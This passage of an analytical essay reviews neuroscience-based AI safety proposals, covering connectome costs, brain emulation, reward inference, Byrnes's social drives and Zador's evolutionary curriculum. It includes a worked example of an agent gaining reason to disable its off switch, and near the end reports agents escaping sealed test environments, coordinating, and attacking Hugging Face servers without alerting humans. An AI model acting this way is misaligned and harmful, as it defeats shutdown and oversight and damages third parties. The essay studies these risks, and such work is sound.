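4. Software uses the barcodes to tell neighbouring neurons apart and to rejoin fragments of the same one.

Mineault and colleagues cite an estimate that a mouse connectome made with barcodes might cost $7 million, after $10 million for equipment. They add that a human connectome "could be within reach" in under ten years for less than $1 billion. Their own figures barely support this, because they expect the running cost to fall below $1 million per cubic centimetre, and at $1 million a brain of 1,300 cubic centimetres would cost $1.3 billion.

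A more exact calculation comes closer to the target, which amounts to about one cent per neuron. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a summary of the longer report, gives the volume of a mouse brain as 420 to 460 cubic millimetres. At the larger volume, $7 million per mouse is about $15 million per cubic centimetre. Mineault and colleagues describe a further 20-fold saving from reading the barcodes in fewer rounds, which would bring the cost of a human brain to about $990 million, or $1.08 billion using the smaller volume. Neither figure includes equipment. The 20-fold saving applies only to imaging, so tracing and data storage would also have to become much cheaper.

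The roadmap calls the $7 million figure "a recent cost estimate" without saying in the text whose it is. According to the reference list, it comes from a 2023 blog post by Sam Rodriques, whose laboratory at the Francis Crick Institute developed PRISM with E11 Bio. Rodriques and Payne are the last two names on the scientific paper about the method, according to Addgene's *E11 Bio PRISM Collection*. E11 Bio therefore has an interest in the estimate, though as a non-profit it stands to gain grants and reputation rather than sales. Rodriques put the main condition, "if it eliminates proofreading", in the post's title. Six days after the roadmap came out, Payne published a more cautious forecast of a 100-fold saving within five years, which would bring the cost of a mouse connectome to between $80 million and $220 million.

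The first full results, which Payne, Sheridan and colleagues (2025) report in *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing*, are promising but come from only 0.01 cubic millimetres of the mouse hippocampus, an area involved in memory. About 80% of the cells had a barcode that no other cell shared, and software traced neurons eight times as far before making an error as it did with a single-colour label. That comparison doesn't show how PRISM performs against electron microscopy, and it covers only neurons that took up the viruses, while a connectome needs all of them.

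A whole mouse brain is about 45,000 times larger than the test volume. Payne planned to increase the volume roughly tenfold each year and finish by the end of 2029. At that pace, starting from the 2025 result, the volume would reach that of a whole mouse brain in about mid-2030. The plan is therefore only slightly behind schedule, but nearly all of the growth has yet to happen.

### What a wiring map leaves out

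A connectome shows which neurons connect, but mostly not how strongly. The size of a synapse is a rough guide to its strength, but the relationship varies a lot, and researchers have not established it for most types of brain cell. A connectome also omits neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that change how whole circuits behave, and the rules by which synapses strengthen or weaken as an animal learns. In the roundworm *C. elegans*, some signals travel outside the synapses, so they spread differently from how one would predict from the wiring.

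Neuroscientists can fill some of these gaps by measuring samples of each cell type and using machine learning to assign properties to the rest. Mineault and colleagues think this could work if the statistical links between a cell's structure and its behaviour prove strong enough.

Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated the whole fruit fly brain, roughly 140,000 neurons, using a very simple model in which each neuron adds up its inputs, gradually loses the charge, and fires when the total passes a threshold. With connections copied from the real connectome, the model reproduced the activity behind feeding and grooming, two behaviours that biologists already understood well. Janne Lappalainen and colleagues took the wiring of the fly's visual system, used training to set the unknown connection strengths, and found that the model's units responded much like the real neurons. These results are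 good evidence that wiring strongly constrains function, at least in circuits that are largely the same from one fly to the next. They are weaker evidence about mammals, whose brains depend more on individual experience.

A connectome does not guarantee a faithful emulation. Scientists published the worm's connectome in 1986, and the worm has only about 300 neurons, yet nobody has emulated it faithfully. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 LessWrong post written with help from an AI model, describes the best current worm simulation as able to move but unable to learn, because its synapse strengths are fixed.

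The same post explains why learning rules matter. Antidepressants, hormones and lack of sleep can all affect learning or mood through molecular changes. An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might therefore resemble the original person at first and then drift, as someone might after years on a drug. If so, the argument that an emulation would have human values applies only to its first minutes or hours. Drift would also be hard to check for, because it would require watching the emulation for a long time and knowing how the original person would have changed.

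### Would an emulation arrive in time?

Supporters of brain emulation want it to arrive before unaligned AI. Rao (2024), in *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop*, describes this as speeding up one technology relative to another. The forecasts are discouraging. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, a companion to the 2025 report, says that emulations of flies or fish larvae could arrive within years, but that emulating mice and humans would need enormous investment. Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a human emulation a few decades away.

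Computing power is a smaller obstacle than data, but still a significant one. Simulations with simple neurons have reached roughly the scale of a human brain, but simulating 30,000 to 50,000 detailed neurons takes about 500 processor-core hours per simulated second. If computing time grew in proportion to the number of neurons, one second of a human brain would need at least 860 million core-hours. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* assumes much more efficient methods and still estimates that one emulation running at normal human speed would need 10,000 to 40,000 high-end AI chips. At the middle of that range, 1% of the world's AI chips in 2026 could run about 20 emulated people.

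The post estimates that even if superintelligent AI took over the research, growing neurons, treating tissue and testing the method on mice would take about six months at best, and more likely over a year. On these estimates, emulation comes too late to be an alternative to other forms of advanced AI. It might be useful afterwards, for example as a record of human values, but that is a different proposal from Bostrom's.

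### Embodied digital twins

An embodied digital twin is meant to be a more practical kind of copy that doesn't require mapping the brain's wiring. Researchers record an animal's movements and as much of its brain activity as they can, and train a network to predict what comes next, much as a language model predicts the next word. They then put the network in control of a simulated body with simulated senses and train it further in a virtual world.

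In the most advanced example, Diego Aldarondo and colleagues trained a network to make a realistic simulated rat body copy the movements of real rats. The network's activity resembled activity in the parts of the real rats' brains that control movement. The result is impressive, but it doesn't support the case for brain data. The network learned from movement alone, so the body and the task were enough to produce the resemblance.

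Bostrom and Anders Sandberg, co-authors of a 2008 roadmap for emulation, offered a strict definition of success. If x(t) is the state of the brain and body at time t, and x̂(t) is the model's prediction from the state at time T₀, then

|x̂(t) − x(t)| < ε for all t > T₀

where ε is the largest error allowed. Mineault and colleagues think this is too strict. Brains may be close to chaotic, in which case a tiny error at the start grows until even an excellent model is wrong about the details. Weather forecasters have the same problem, but they can still describe the climate.

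The embodied Turing test, which Zador and others proposed in 2022, is a test of climate in this sense. A virtual animal passes if a judge watching it in a virtual environment can't tell it from a real one. A virtual beaver has to behave as beavers do, including in places it has never been, but it doesn't have to do what a particular beaver did yesterday. This makes it a reasonable test of realism but a much weaker test of safety, because the judge sees only behaviour, and a dangerous tendency might appear only rarely.

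Data are scarce here too. Open archives hold about 3.3 million neuron-hours of recordings from single neurons in animals. A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, so this equals less than three minutes of recording from one whole mouse brain. Brain activity is partly redundant, so recording a sample of neurons may be enough. Nobody can yet say how large the sample would have to be, because estimates of the number of independent patterns in mouse brain activity range from about 10,000 to a million.

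The safety argument assumes that only a few of the systems that could behave intelligently would behave in ways people find safe. Brain recordings, a body and perhaps a connectome each rule out some of the possible systems, and Mineault and colleagues hope that most of those left are safe. They acknowledge that this is unproved and hard to evaluate. The argument has an obvious gap, because the data favour systems that resemble the animal, and the animal may be dangerous.

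The final stage of training creates another difficulty. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* compares this stage to the reinforcement learning that companies use to turn a raw language model into a chatbot. Reinforcement learning needs a reward function, and the twin may learn to satisfy it in ways that no animal would. The more a twin depends on this stage, the less its origins in brain data can guarantee about its behavior. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish simulation, which matches a system's outputs, from emulation, which produces them through the same internal causes. In their example, a language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer's style but would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out. A twin trained on patchy recordings would have more information than the diary model, but could fail in the same way.

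### Human reasoning as a set of readable parts

The most abstract proposal, for better cognitive architectures, doesn't copy neurons at all. Older architectures covered a few laboratory tasks each, and experts built them by hand. The six contributors to the roadmap's chapter on the subject want to learn a much broader one from data. They would collect people's behaviour on a large set of tasks, with measurements such as eye movements and reaction times, and use it to train three models:

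- A *behavioural* model predicts what a person, or an animal, would do in a given task.
- A *cognitive* model takes the task and the behaviour, and writes a short program that could explain it.
- An *inference* model runs such programs quickly and approximately, imitating the shortcuts of a person with limited time and attention.

The programs are probabilistic, which means that they include random choices. Run forwards, a program generates behaviour. Run backwards, it works out what probably caused some behaviour, using Bayes' rule:

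P(cause | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | cause) × P(cause)

Suppose a shopper is equally likely to know or not to know that a nearby shop has closed. A shopper who knows walks past it 90% of the time, and one who doesn't know walks past it 10% of the time. If the shopper walks past, the program calculates a 90% chance that the shopper knew. The belief and the decision are separate lines of code, so an inspector can read and test each one and add a safety rule between them. In an ordinary neural network, both would be spread across millions of weights.

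This idea is attractive for assurance, but the contributors also want their programming language to accept large neural networks as building blocks, which weakens the case for it. A line of code that calls a language model is only as readable as the model itself. Checking each part separately also doesn't guarantee that the parts are safe together. And a program that reproduces someone's choices may not reflect how that person made them, just as an accurate twin of the visual system may not work like the real one.

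The behavioural model is the furthest along. Researchers have fine-tuned a language model, Centaur, on data from 160 psychology tasks, and it can predict people's choices in many of them. But *NeuroAI for AI Safety* points out that a model of behaviour doesn't explain the constraints and learning that produce the behaviour. That explanation has to come from the cognitive model, which nobody has built at scale. The roadmap describes the technical risks of the whole programme as mostly independent of one another and presents this as reassuring, but independent risks add up when every part has to work. If the finished architecture needs new data, new models and a new programming language, and each has a 70% chance of working, the chance that all three work is only 34%.

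### The ARC puzzles

The chapter recommends using tasks on which people far outperform AI to identify the human abilities worth copying. Its leading example is ARC, a set of puzzles devised by François Chollet. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule. NeuroAI for AI Safety reported that language models had not solved ARC to human level, even with "biologically implausible compute budgets".

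That claim was out of date within a month. On 20 December 2024, Chollet announced that OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7% on the first version of ARC, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing (Willison, 2024). The roadmap's second version, published in April 2025, kept the original sentence. By March 2026, AI systems had effectively saturated the first two versions of ARC, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

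The third version, released that month, replaced the grids with small games without instructions. People could solve all of them, while every leading AI model scored below 1%. This gap lasted about six months. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 99.9% in September 2026 and needed fewer moves than the typical person on 96% of the levels. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has since reached 100%.

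These results remove the chapter's best evidence that AI needs built-in human-like assumptions to learn new tasks efficiently. They also make its plan harder to carry out, because collecting a large set of human data takes years, and a task that separates people from machines may now stop doing so in months. ARC's games are small, have fixed rules and don't resemble the open-ended world, so there may be other gaps between people and machines, but the contributors would need to find gaps that last long enough to collect the data.

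Astra's behavior in an unfamiliar game partly supports them. Astra wrote itself a compact description of the objects, rules and planned moves in its own shorthand. This is close to the kind of program the chapter describes, and Astra produced it without any special architecture. If AI systems write readable descriptions of the world unprompted, a new programming language may matter less than making sure those descriptions reflect what the system is doing.

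The scores suggest that this will be difficult. Astra's best score was 62.7% when it had to rely on the notes it wrote. It reached 99.9% only when the testing software also preserved its reasoning between moves, and ARC Prize's staff could not see that reasoning.

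## Finding the brain's goals and giving them to AI

A program that reasons like a person still needs goals. Two further chapters of the roadmap each describe a way to find those goals in the brain. One is to infer what the brain learns to pursue, and the other is to put AI through a version of the evolution that shaped the brain.

Mineault and colleagues start from a 2019 proposal by Richards and others, who describe any learning system by its architecture, learning rules and loss functions. Architecture and learning rules can depend heavily on whether a system is made of cells or chips, but a loss function doesn't, so engineers could in principle copy one from a brain to a machine. They could also keep the drives behind cooperation and care and leave out aggression, power-seeking and sycophancy. Mineault and colleagues add that the right values for an AI system may differ from human ones,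 because competitors for the same niche tend to conflict.

"NeuroAI for AI Safety" considers three ways to find the brain's goals: comparing artificial networks with brain recordings, inferring rewards from dopamine or behaviour, and cataloguing drives that evolved long ago.

### Why comparing networks with brains has stalled

Researchers can train one network to name objects and another to fill in missing parts of pictures, then compare each network's internal activity with recordings from the visual cortex. The reasoning is that the network that matches better has a loss function closer to the brain's. This approach has taught neuroscientists a lot, for example that networks that learn to navigate develop units much like the cells that track an animal's position.

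Brain-Score, a public benchmark, ranks networks by how well they match such recordings. If the rankings helped researchers get closer to the brain's loss functions, scores should rise over time. Mineault and colleagues plotted visual scores on nine datasets and found they had stayed flat for six years, while AI systems saturated many other benchmarks.

One likely reason is that networks trained with very different loss functions predict brain data equally well. In a study the roadmap cites, a network trained to predict the next word and one trained to translate German into English predicted people's brain responses to podcasts equally well. The listeners spoke only English, so their brains were not learning to translate German. The tested networks may also be too alike, since engineers built most of them for similar purposes, and small changes to the scoring method can reorder the rankings.

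To remedy this, the roadmap suggests benchmarks designed to distinguish between models, a wider range of networks, and experiments on living animals. These might well start improving the scores again, but it is less clear that they would help with safety. Most of this work concerns perception, movement and memory, and even a complete account of what the visual cortex learns to do would not explain why people act morally, for example by keeping promises.

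### Working out rewards from dopamine and behaviour

Reward functions are closer to what safety researchers need. Many dopamine neurons signal a reward prediction error, the gap between what an animal expected and what it got. In the standard theory, the error δ is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where r is the reward just received, V(s) is the future reward the animal expected a moment ago, V(s′) is what it expects now, and γ is a number from 0 to 1 that discounts the future. Mineault and colleagues suggest measuring δ and solving for r.

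This is difficult because V is also hidden inside the animal. Suppose a trial ends with a sip of juice, so that V(s′) is zero, and the dopamine signal corresponds to −2. The animal may have expected 5 and received 3, or expected 10 and received 8. Different dopamine neurons also carry different signals, which change with the animal's internal state.

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour and looks for a reward function that would make it sensible. Usually, many reward functions fit. Someone who never steals may care about the owner or may only fear the police, and the two motives produce the same behaviour until the person is sure of escaping punishment. A powerful AI system might often be in that position. Current methods also assume that people choose fairly rationally, and work only in small, simple settings. Adding brain recordings could narrow the range of possible reward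 functions, but hardly anyone has tried it.

Data on the relevant drives are also scarce. Much human research uses gambling games or small sums of money, which reveal little about affection or parental care. The best-understood example of a learned reward comes from songbirds. A young bird memorises an older bird's song, then practises it, and its dopamine neurons respond when a note comes out better or worse than expected. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals, according to *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an Asterisk essay by the roadmap's co-author Adam Marblestone. A brain can therefore build a reward from something it has learned and turn that reward off when the situation changes.

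### What a reward that saturates would change

Mineault and colleagues stress that real rewards are more complicated than those in textbook reinforcement learning, which treats reward as a fixed function of the environment. The brain generates its rewards internally, splits them among many drives, such as food, sleep and social recognition, and changes them over a lifetime. Many are also homeostatic, meaning they shrink as the animal satisfies a need and can even become unpleasant.

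In a simple version of the theory, reward is the amount by which an action brings the body closer to a set point. If the set point is 100 and a thirsty animal is at 60, a drink worth 30 moves it to 90 and gives a reward of 30. A second drink of the same size moves it from 10 below the set point to 20 above, so the reward is −10. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds ample evidence that, for basic bodily needs, internal state changes dopamine signals in a way compatible with the theory. The evidence for extending the theory to social needs is newer, and the extension to money is still a proposal.

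The paper-clip thought experiment shows why this might matter. Mineault and colleagues argue that an agent with homeostatic drives would get less and less reward from turning the world into paper clips, which would probably prevent catastrophe. An agent with a set point of 1,000 paper clips would have no reason to make a millionth. But the reward has to stop or reverse. If it shrinks but stays positive, an agent with no other goal will always prefer to make one more.

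A set point would not remove the agent's incentive to avoid being switched off, either. Suppose it earns one unit of reward for every day on which it has exactly 1,000 paper clips. If there is a 1% chance each day that people will switch it off, its expected total reward is about 100 units. If it cuts that chance to 0.1%, the total rises to about 1,000. The agent therefore has a strong reason to disable the off switch, even though it gains nothing from making more than 1,000 paper clips.

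Mineault and colleagues note that some human drives, such as the drive for food, don't saturate fully. People can store energy as fat but can't store much water, which may be why thirst ends more completely than appetite. An AI system could store almost anything, so its drives might not saturate fully either. The roadmap's other suggested safeguards, concern for others and caution about irreversible changes, would probably do more than satiation to stop the agent. But Mineault and colleagues also say that social instincts are among the least understood primary rewards.

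### Steven Byrnes's two subsystems

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, has done the most detailed work on how innate drives might produce social behaviour. He divides the brain into two parts. The *learning subsystem*, which includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, makes up roughly 96% of the brain by his estimate and learns almost everything from scratch. The *steering subsystem*, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is largely innate and supplies the rewards and other signals that train the learning subsystem.

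This raises a puzzle. People feel ashamed of embarrassing themselves in front of a famous scientist, but no gene can refer to a famous scientist. Byrnes's answer relies on circuits called *Thought Assessors*. Marblestone explained them using a fear of spiders in a December 2025 interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*:

1. Something small and dark skitters towards a person. The steering subsystem, which has its own crude visual system, triggers a flinch.
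2. A circuit in the learning subsystem learns to predict the flinch from whatever else was active in the brain just before it.
3. That activity includes learned concepts, so eventually the word "spider" is enough to set off the prediction.
4. The steering subsystem reacts to the prediction, although it has no concept of a spider.

Shame could attach to the opinion of a famous scientist in the same way. Byrnes thinks there may be hundreds or thousands of these predictors.

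Asterisk describes two findings that fit the theory. A 2023 atlas of the mouse brain found a disproportionate number of distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if most of the specific instructions produced by evolution were there. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard has found circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and drive the animal to seek company. The atlas is only weak support, since these regions also regulate hormones, breathing and temperature, and might need many cell types for those jobs alone. Marblestone says the theory is far from validated in its details, and called it very speculative on the Dwarkesh Podcast.

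Byrnes proposes to reverse-engineer the innate drives behind human social and moral behaviour, edit them, and install them in AI. Mineault and colleagues summarise this plan but choose not to evaluate it separately, because it overlaps with their other proposals. This is a missed opportunity, because they consider how the brain builds learned rewards from innate ones an open question, and Byrnes offers a specific answer that experimenters could test.

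Marblestone has since put more emphasis on the idea. He argues in Asterisk that AI researchers have largely mastered architectures and learning rules but have underexplored training signals. He wants to compare the steering circuits of related species with different social instincts, much as he and Payne proposed to Congress. But he expects the research to take more than a few years, and says that even a perfect understanding of how the brain steers itself might not apply to a superintelligence. He also says that if large language models can reach general intelligence without a brain-like design, Byrnes's model is of little use for AI safety.

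### Whether the good drives come apart from the bad

The plan to copy selectively assumes that compassion can be copied without cruelty. Byrnes's own later work makes this look harder. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2024) sketches how innate circuits could give rise to compassion, friendship, spite and a sense of fairness. *Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025) treats compassion and spite as products of a single circuit with four kinds of reward. When the brain classes someone as a friend, the circuit rewards seeing them happy and having their approval. When the brain classes someone as an enemy, the circuit rewards provoking them and seeing them suffer.

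An obvious edit would be to fix the circuit permanently on "friend", which would remove its hostile half. A reader of *Social drives 2* (Byrnes, 2025) asked how a desire for approval could have led people to start punishing norm-breakers, and Byrnes replied that punishment probably begins on the hostile side. Alice gets angry with Beth for getting in her way, onlookers learn to read anger as a sign of what someone values, and later people punish norm-breakers partly to display their own values. If this is right, an AI system without the hostile half might follow norms but have less reason to enforce them. That may be acceptable, or even preferable in a machine, but the system would then differ from the human one, whose results people know. Byrnes also says that, as far as he knows, nobody has found the neurons that would separate friends from enemies.

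Byrnes, the plan's main advocate, worries most about the setting in which the AI would run. In his annual review, *My AGI safety research* (Byrnes, 2025), he writes that the plan has "severe issues, which might or might not be solvable at all". Human social instincts may have good effects only in an agent that runs at human speed, lives among people and can't overpower them, and these conditions may have to hold for as long as the agent runs. A fast and powerful AI system would meet none of them. His worry is close to the objection that people behave well partly because of courts and reputations.

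Byrnes still treats human drives as a possible starting point. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, 2026) argues that if people can bring about a good future, sufficiently human-like AI probably can too. Much depends on how human-like the AI would have to be. Byrnes also writes in *New version of Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (Byrnes, 2026) that no one yet knows what code to write for the reward function.

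Some researchers doubt that AI needs human-like motives. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith (2025) argues that an AI system with alien motives can still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. Byrnes finds alien motives unnerving because no agent with such motives has ever existed. The disagreement depends partly on what kind of AI is coming. In *My AGI safety research*, posted on 4 December, Byrnes (2026) still expects the danger to come from an algorithm like the cortex's, more powerful than language models. If advanced AI keeps developing from language models, there may be no obvious place to install a set of innate drives.

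### Zador's evolutionary curriculum

In his chapter of the roadmap, Anthony Zador proposes developing AI systems through stages like those of evolution. Good priorities would form along the way, so nobody would have to decode the brain's drives. Zador mainly wants to prevent "alien errors", mistakes that no person or animal would make. A standard example is an image classifier that calls a cow on sand a camel because it relies on the background. Animals rarely make this mistake because they had to pick out predators and prey from the background early in their evolution.

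The curriculum would begin with movement and simple sensing, then add more senses, predators and prey, competition, cooperation and finally tool use. Each generation would pass what it had learned to the next through a *genomic bottleneck*, a code far smaller than the network it produces. Zador would use gradient descent, the usual method for training networks, because it is much faster than random mutation.

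The bottleneck is based on a comparison between the brain and the genome. Mineault and colleagues put the information needed to specify the brain's wiring at up to 10^15 bits and the genome at 3 × 10^9 nucleotides, and call the gap at least six orders of magnitude. A nucleotide is one of four letters, so it carries two bits:

10^15 ÷ (2 × 3 × 10^9) ≈ 170,000

That is a little over five orders of magnitude. It would reach six if only a tenth of the genome helped to specify the wiring. Either way, the genome is too small to list every connection, so it has to encode general rules for growing them.

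Researchers have built artificial versions in which a small network generates the connection strengths of a larger one, or the probabilities from which to draw them. These large networks can perform well before any learning of their own. A compact code can still carry alien errors, although Zador expects compression to filter them out because such a code has no room for quirks. The rule "sand means camel" is very short and works on most photographs, so it could pass through the bottleneck more easily than a full account of what a cow looks like. The early tasks would have to remove this error by making the background a poor guide to the animal.

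### The search example

Zador illustrates the value of stages with a search problem. Suppose that reaching a good solution takes 20 choices between left and right. An exhaustive search has to try up to

2^20 = 1,048,576 paths.

Four waypoints split the route into five segments of four choices each. Each segment has 2^4 = 16 paths, so the whole search takes at most

5 × 16 = 80 paths,

about 13,000 times fewer.

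The arithmetic is right, but it applies only if the searcher knows the waypoints and can recognise each one on arrival. Otherwise, the searcher has to carry all 16 possible endpoints of the first segment into the second, then all 256 into the third, and ends up with 16^5 paths, which is 2^20 again. The waypoints must also lie on the way to the target.

Evolution provides only part of this knowledge. Fossils and living species show roughly the order in which abilities appeared, but not which internal settings of an artificial network correspond to them. Zador would presumably check whether a network had reached a waypoint by giving it a test, such as catching simulated prey. Many different networks could pass, and some might be bad starting points for the next stage. Brain-Score has a similar weakness, since networks trained with different loss functions can get the same score.

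### Domesticating AI

The social stages matter most for safety. Zador compares the result to domestication. Dogs read human signals well because they share basic circuits for emotion and social life with people, and an AI system that had passed through similar stages might be just as easy to align with human values.

But dogs and people inherited those circuits from a common ancestor, whereas an AI system would share only the exercises and might solve them in its own way. Dog breeders also controlled which animals reproduced for thousands of years and were never at risk of being outwitted. The curriculum teaches hunting and competition before cooperation, so it could instil some of the aggression that Mineault and colleagues hope to leave out. The chapter doesn't report any trial of the full curriculum. A small one would be a useful first test, particularly if it measured willingness to harm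 others as well as accuracy on cows.

Zador also uses the curriculum to address the paper-clip problem, which he sees as a failure to balance goals. Engineers usually add several goals together with fixed weights:

L = β₁L₁ + β₂L₂ + β₃L₃

In practice one term often dominates. A thirsty zebra at a water hole full of crocodiles has to weigh thirst against fear each time, and evolution has removed the zebras that did this badly. This is a good argument for training AI in varied situations with changing needs. But zebras balance their goals without giving any weight to the welfare of the grass they eat, so such training doesn't guarantee that an AI's goals will include human welfare.

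### What current AI lacks

Some of the chapter's case rests on claims about what AI can't do. The claim about alien errors still looks sound for image classifiers. In experiments by Reznik and colleagues, they often disagreed with people even after robust training. The claim about autonomy is now much weaker. Zador wrote in 2025 that AI systems couldn't explore unfamiliar environments and adapt to them as even simple organisms can, but GPT-6 Astra's results on the ARC games are strong evidence against that.

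Zador's later essay in The Transmitter, *What AI can learn from hunger* (2026), describes a more alarming case. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were taking a cybersecurity test in supposedly sealed environments. They broke out and began to communicate, and roughly 700 joined a multi-day attack on the servers of the AI company Hugging Face, which nobody had asked them to do. One agent wrote that they should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm", then went back to work when another urged it on. A few agents withdrew, but almost none tried to alert a human.

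Zador concludes that the agents knew they were breaking the rules but did not care. He defines both words functionally. A system knows that an action is harmful if it represents that fact internally, and it cares if the fact changes what it does. He proposes a remedy from biology, which is to give a small set of wants lasting control over a much larger cognitive system, as hunger has in animals.

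This is a better argument for studying drives than the one in his 2025 chapter, because it no longer depends on AI being incapable. The incident shows that knowing a rule isn't enough to make an agent follow it, though it doesn't show that a built-in drive would have restrained the agents. A mistaken drive with durable control would also be just as hard to dislodge as a good one. An aversion to harm would be harder to build than hunger, because the body can measure its own energy stores directly, but no simple sensor detects harm to another company's servers. An AI system would have to connect an innate aversion to a learned concept of harm, as Byrnes's Thought Assessors are supposed to do, and keep that connection intact as its concepts changed.
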